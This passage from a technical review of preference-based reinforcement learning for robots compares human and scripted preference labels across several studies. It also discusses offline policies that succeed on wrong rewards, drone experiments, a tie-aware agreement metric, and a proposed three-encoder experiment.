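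In the first round, human labels worked better than scripted ones. The robot had only explored by then, so people and the script judged the same pairs for all three tasks. After one update and 20,000 steps of training, the returns were 0.66 with human labels and 0.54 with scripted labels for standing, 0.87 and 0.69 for walking, and 1.01 and 0.96 for running. The two sets of labels matched on only 71% of the pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

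Metcalf and colleagues attribute the advantage of human labels to ties. The crowd rated some pairs of segments as equal, while the oracle always preferred one segment, however small the difference in reward. When the reward model gives two segments the same score, a tie doesn't change the scores, but a choice pushes them apart with a gradient of 0.5. So a scripted labeller that returns ties might narrow the gap.

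These labels are also better than one person could give, because each combined up to 50 of the study's roughly 280,000 answers. The owner of a household robot would answer alone, and a kappa of 0.1 in the first round suggests that individual answers were very inconsistent.

The study shows that an encoder trained alongside the reward model can learn from human labels. It didn't include plain PEBBLE trained on the same labels, so it doesn't show whether REED also needs fewer labels than PEBBLE when people provide them.

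### Can human labels change which method wins?

Metcalf and colleagues tested only one method, so their results cannot show whether methods rank the same with real people. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of reward model on scripted labels and on labels from a crowd of about 100 people with no robotics experience. One scores each step separately, and the other is a transformer that takes the surrounding steps into account. The table gives average scores on nine D4RL locomotion datasets, where 100 is expert level. Each row is for a different offline algorithm used to train the policy.

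| Policy training | Script, separate steps | Script, transformer | Crowd, separate steps | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit Q-learning | 74 | 71 | 73 | 69 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 51 | 52 | 50 | 56 |
| TD3+BC | 75 | 63 | 52 | 72 |

With TD3+BC, the step-by-step model leads by 12 points on scripted labels but trails by 20 on human ones. With the other two algorithms, the order is the same for both kinds of labels. Each score is an average of only three training runs, so the reversal needs to be replicated, but it shows that scripted labels can't be relied on for choosing between reward models.

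Human labels sometimes worked better than scripted ones, leading to higher scores on each of five Atari games, although some of the differences were tiny. *Preference Transformer* (2023) gives an example of what a script can miss. In a maze, people considered which way a simulated robot was heading, but the scripted labeller did not.

The crowd's labels were probably cleaner than ordinary users' labels would be. Yuan and colleagues gave workers five examples with explanations and discarded labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on pairs that experts had judged. In a driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. A robot's owner would have no expert judgments to check labels against, and filtering by them would remove personal preferences along with mistakes.

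The average difference can also be small when the difference on one dataset is large. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, scores were 3 points lower on average with human labels, but on one set of recordings of a two-legged walker the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8, or about five standard errors.

### FB-PbRL with human labels

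Yang and colleagues tested the fine-tuned version of FB-PbRL on existing human labels for two simulated manipulation tasks. In Pen, a robot hand manipulates a pen, and each of two datasets has 100 labelled pairs. The button-pressing task has 200 labelled pairs. They compared FB-PbRL with other methods, including DPPO, which An, Lee and colleagues (2023) presented in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. DPPO trains a policy to act more like the preferred segments than the rejected ones. The table gives means and standard deviations across runs.

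| Dataset | FB-PbRL | DPPO | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-human | 70.2 ± 9.8 | 76.3 ± 14.4 | 4.5 ± 1.8 |
| Pen-cloned | 89.0 ± 10.1 | 75.1 ± 7.7 | 14.4 ± 8.2 |
| Button press | 71.2 ± 9.5 | 50.4 ± 9.6 | 70.0 ± 8.8 |

DPPO's lead on Pen-human and FB-PbRL's lead over LiRE on button press are well within the spread. FB-PbRL's 14-point lead over DPPO on Pen-cloned is larger than either method's standard deviation, and is about 2.4 standard errors if both methods had five runs. FB-PbRL also clearly beat LiRE on Pen and DPPO on button press, so it is the only one of the three that did well on both tasks.

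The Pen comparison has two weaknesses. Yang and colleagues copied DPPO's scores from the paper by An and colleagues instead of rerunning DPPO. They also modified FB-PbRL for Pen, adding encoders and a component for imitating recorded actions.

The human labels for Pen are also puzzling, because 60% of them in one dataset and 55% in the other contradict the programmed reward. With 100 pairs per dataset, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so these figures may reflect only random answers. When Yang and colleagues raised the share of corrupted labels in their quadruped tests towards 50%, every method they tested got worse and FB-PbRL's advantage shrank. They conclude that poor labels are the main limit on their method's performance on Pen.

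But if good labels were essential on Pen, labels like these should not lead to a score of 89. Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the *true* reward with implicit Q-learning, and these scored 78 on Pen-human and 83 on Pen-cloned, apparently on the same scale. Perhaps people were judging something that is associated with success but that the reward measures poorly in short clips. Or perhaps the policy learned most of its skill from the recordings. Running FB-PbRL on Pen without the preference loss, as Yang and colleagues did on two walking tasks, would help to decide between these explanations.

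### How a policy can succeed with the wrong reward

Shin and colleagues found that useless rewards can still produce good offline policies. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies, many of them on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true reward. On many standard datasets, the policies trained on these wrong rewards did well, and a few beat policies trained on the true reward.

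This happens because many offline algorithms are pessimistic. They cannot try unfamiliar actions, so they assign a low reward to anything outside the recordings. Suppose a one-legged hopper receives a wrong reward of −0.5 for every step of good hopping, and the algorithm assigns −1 to every step outside the recordings. With a discount factor of 0.99, hopping forever is worth −50. The recordings stop when the robot falls, so the algorithm values a fall at about −100. The policy therefore learns to keep hopping, even though the reward penalises hopping. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay within the recordings a *survival instinct*.

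Staying within the recordings helps only if it means behaving well. In many of the hopper and walker datasets, longer trajectories also had higher returns. Where the recordings came from many different policies, there were more ways to keep going, and the reward mattered more. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, and policies trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitating the data. Shin and colleagues found that a zero or constant reward also made policies much worse in a maze dataset where the robot travels to random goals.

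Li and colleagues recommend training policies on wrong rewards as a control. They estimate how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour by

$$\text{bias}=\frac{J^*}{J^*-J_{\text{wrong}}},$$

where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is the lowest return from the three wrong rewards. If $J^*$ is 100 and $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is 80, the bias is 5, and a better reward model can add at most 20 points. If $J_{\text{wrong}}$ is 20, the bias is 1.25 and there are 80 points to gain.

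Even on data with a high bias, a difference in return between two reward models is still meaningful, because the survival instinct usually hides such differences rather than creating them. The problem affects online methods such as REED differently, because their robots keep trying new behaviour. Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL's locomotion datasets because of the survival instinct, but their Pen datasets also come from D4RL.

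### From simulated clips to a real drone

Merk and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that policies trained on human preferences can work on hardware. They trained a policy to fly loops using simulated clips, and it worked on a real 220-gram drone without further training. They also taught the drone a vertical figure of eight using human comparisons instead of a hand-written reward, without changing any settings.

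The paper's method, REC, trains five reward models and uses their disagreement to estimate how uncertain each step's reward is. When the rewards are uncertain, REC's predicted preference moves closer to 50%. With scripted labels, REC reached 88% of the return of policies trained on the hand-written reward, compared with 55% for a standard method. But each result comes from three runs with a large spread, and the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. In the real flights, all four policies completed the loops, including the standard method's, so the flights don't show which method learned better.

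The human annotator chose the first clip more often than the second, by 519 to 405 excluding ties, a pattern that the usual labelling scripts don't simulate. If each clip were equally likely to be the better one, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. Some of the gap may be justified, because the hand-written reward also favoured the first clip, by 527 to 473. A habit of choosing the first clip would act much like random error if software shuffled the clips, but it would become a consistent bias towards newer behaviour if that always came first.

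Merk and colleagues also point out that people watching a clip can judge the drone's path but not its energy use or rotation commands. An encoder may preserve this information, but the reward head can learn little about it from labels based on video. Their reward models have no pretrained encoder, and the experiments on REED, PREC and FB-PbRL all took place in simulation.

### Scoring a reward model on human comparisons

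Researchers can test a reward model on new human comparisons without training a policy. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, use a measure that takes ties into account:

$$\text{TAC}=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that the reward and the person rank the same way, and $Q$ is the number they rank oppositely. $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs tied only in the person's judgement. The coefficient is 1 for full agreement, about 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for complete disagreement. For the drone's hand-written reward, $P=561$, $Q=363$, $X=0$ and $Y=76$, which gives a coefficient of only 0.21.

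In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for a simulated lunar lander to match one researcher's preferences. Six saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the trajectories' returns. Policies trained on the first group's rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of trials, compared with 20% for the second group. The difference is barely significant (one-sided $p=0.042$), but it suggests that agreement with human comparisons is a useful guide to policy performance. High agreement does not guarantee a good policy, however. The reward model in the robot-feeding experiment would have scored about 0.95 on new pairs, yet its policy often carried the spoon past the mouth.

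Muslimani and colleagues also turned the coefficient into a training loss, Soft-TAC, which limits the influence of labels that strongly contradict the model's scores. Suppose the model scores the rejected segment 3 points above the preferred one. The gradient correcting the scores is 0.95 with cross-entropy, but 0.01 with Soft-TAC at a sensitivity setting of 1. The smaller gradient protects a good model from wrong labels, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels when the model is confidently wrong.

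### A test with three encoders

A direct test would compare three encoders with the same design and size, using the four-legged robot with a floor-colour sensor:

1. Researchers record a million varied steps in simulation and set some trajectories aside for testing.
2. One encoder learns to predict the change in state from the remaining recordings, as in PREC, and then freezes. A second keeps random weights. A third starts from random weights and learns only from preference labels. All three use the same kind of reward head.
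3. Thirty people compare clips under two instructions, "walk smoothly" and "keep off the white tiles". For each instruction, they label 1,000 training pairs once and 400 test pairs five times. At four seconds per answer, this takes less than seven hours in total.
4. Each encoder's reward model trains on 50, 200 or 1,000 labels, with 0%, 10% or 20% of them flipped. This makes 27 combinations per instruction, and the researchers repeat each one with five random seeds.
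5. They score each reward model on the test pairs, train a policy on it and measure the policy's programmed return. People also compare clips of the finished policies without knowing which encoder each one used.

Human labels already contain errors, and the flips add more. If 10% of the original answers are wrong, flipping 20% at random raises the error rate to 26%. The repeated answers on the test pairs show how often people agree, which limits how accurate any reward model can be. A policy trained on zero reward shows how much the recordings alone contribute.

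| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The pretrained encoder predicts people's choices best, especially with 50 labels | Features learned from the recordings reduce the number of human labels needed |
| The pretrained and random encoders do equally well, and both beat the label-trained one | Freezing helps, but learning about movement adds nothing |
| The label-trained encoder overtakes the pretrained one at 1,000 labels | Pretraining helps when labels are scarce, but the frozen features lack something people care about |
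| The pretrained encoder's lead grows as more labels are flipped | Pretraining also reduces the harm from wrong labels |
| The pretrained encoder wins on smooth walking but fails on white tiles | Its features have lost the floor colour |
| The encoders differ on the test pairs, but their policies earn equal returns | The recordings or the policy algorithm may be hiding differences in the reward models, especially if zero reward does equally well |
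| The encoders match on the test pairs, but their policies earn different returns | The test pairs miss behaviour that the policies produce, or the programmed reward differs from what people want |

In the last case, the blind comparisons would show whether people also prefer the policies with higher returns. The researchers should then repeat the experiment with scripted labels on the same training pairs. If the three encoders rank in the same order, that would support using scripted labels to choose between encoders; otherwise, the choice needs human labels.
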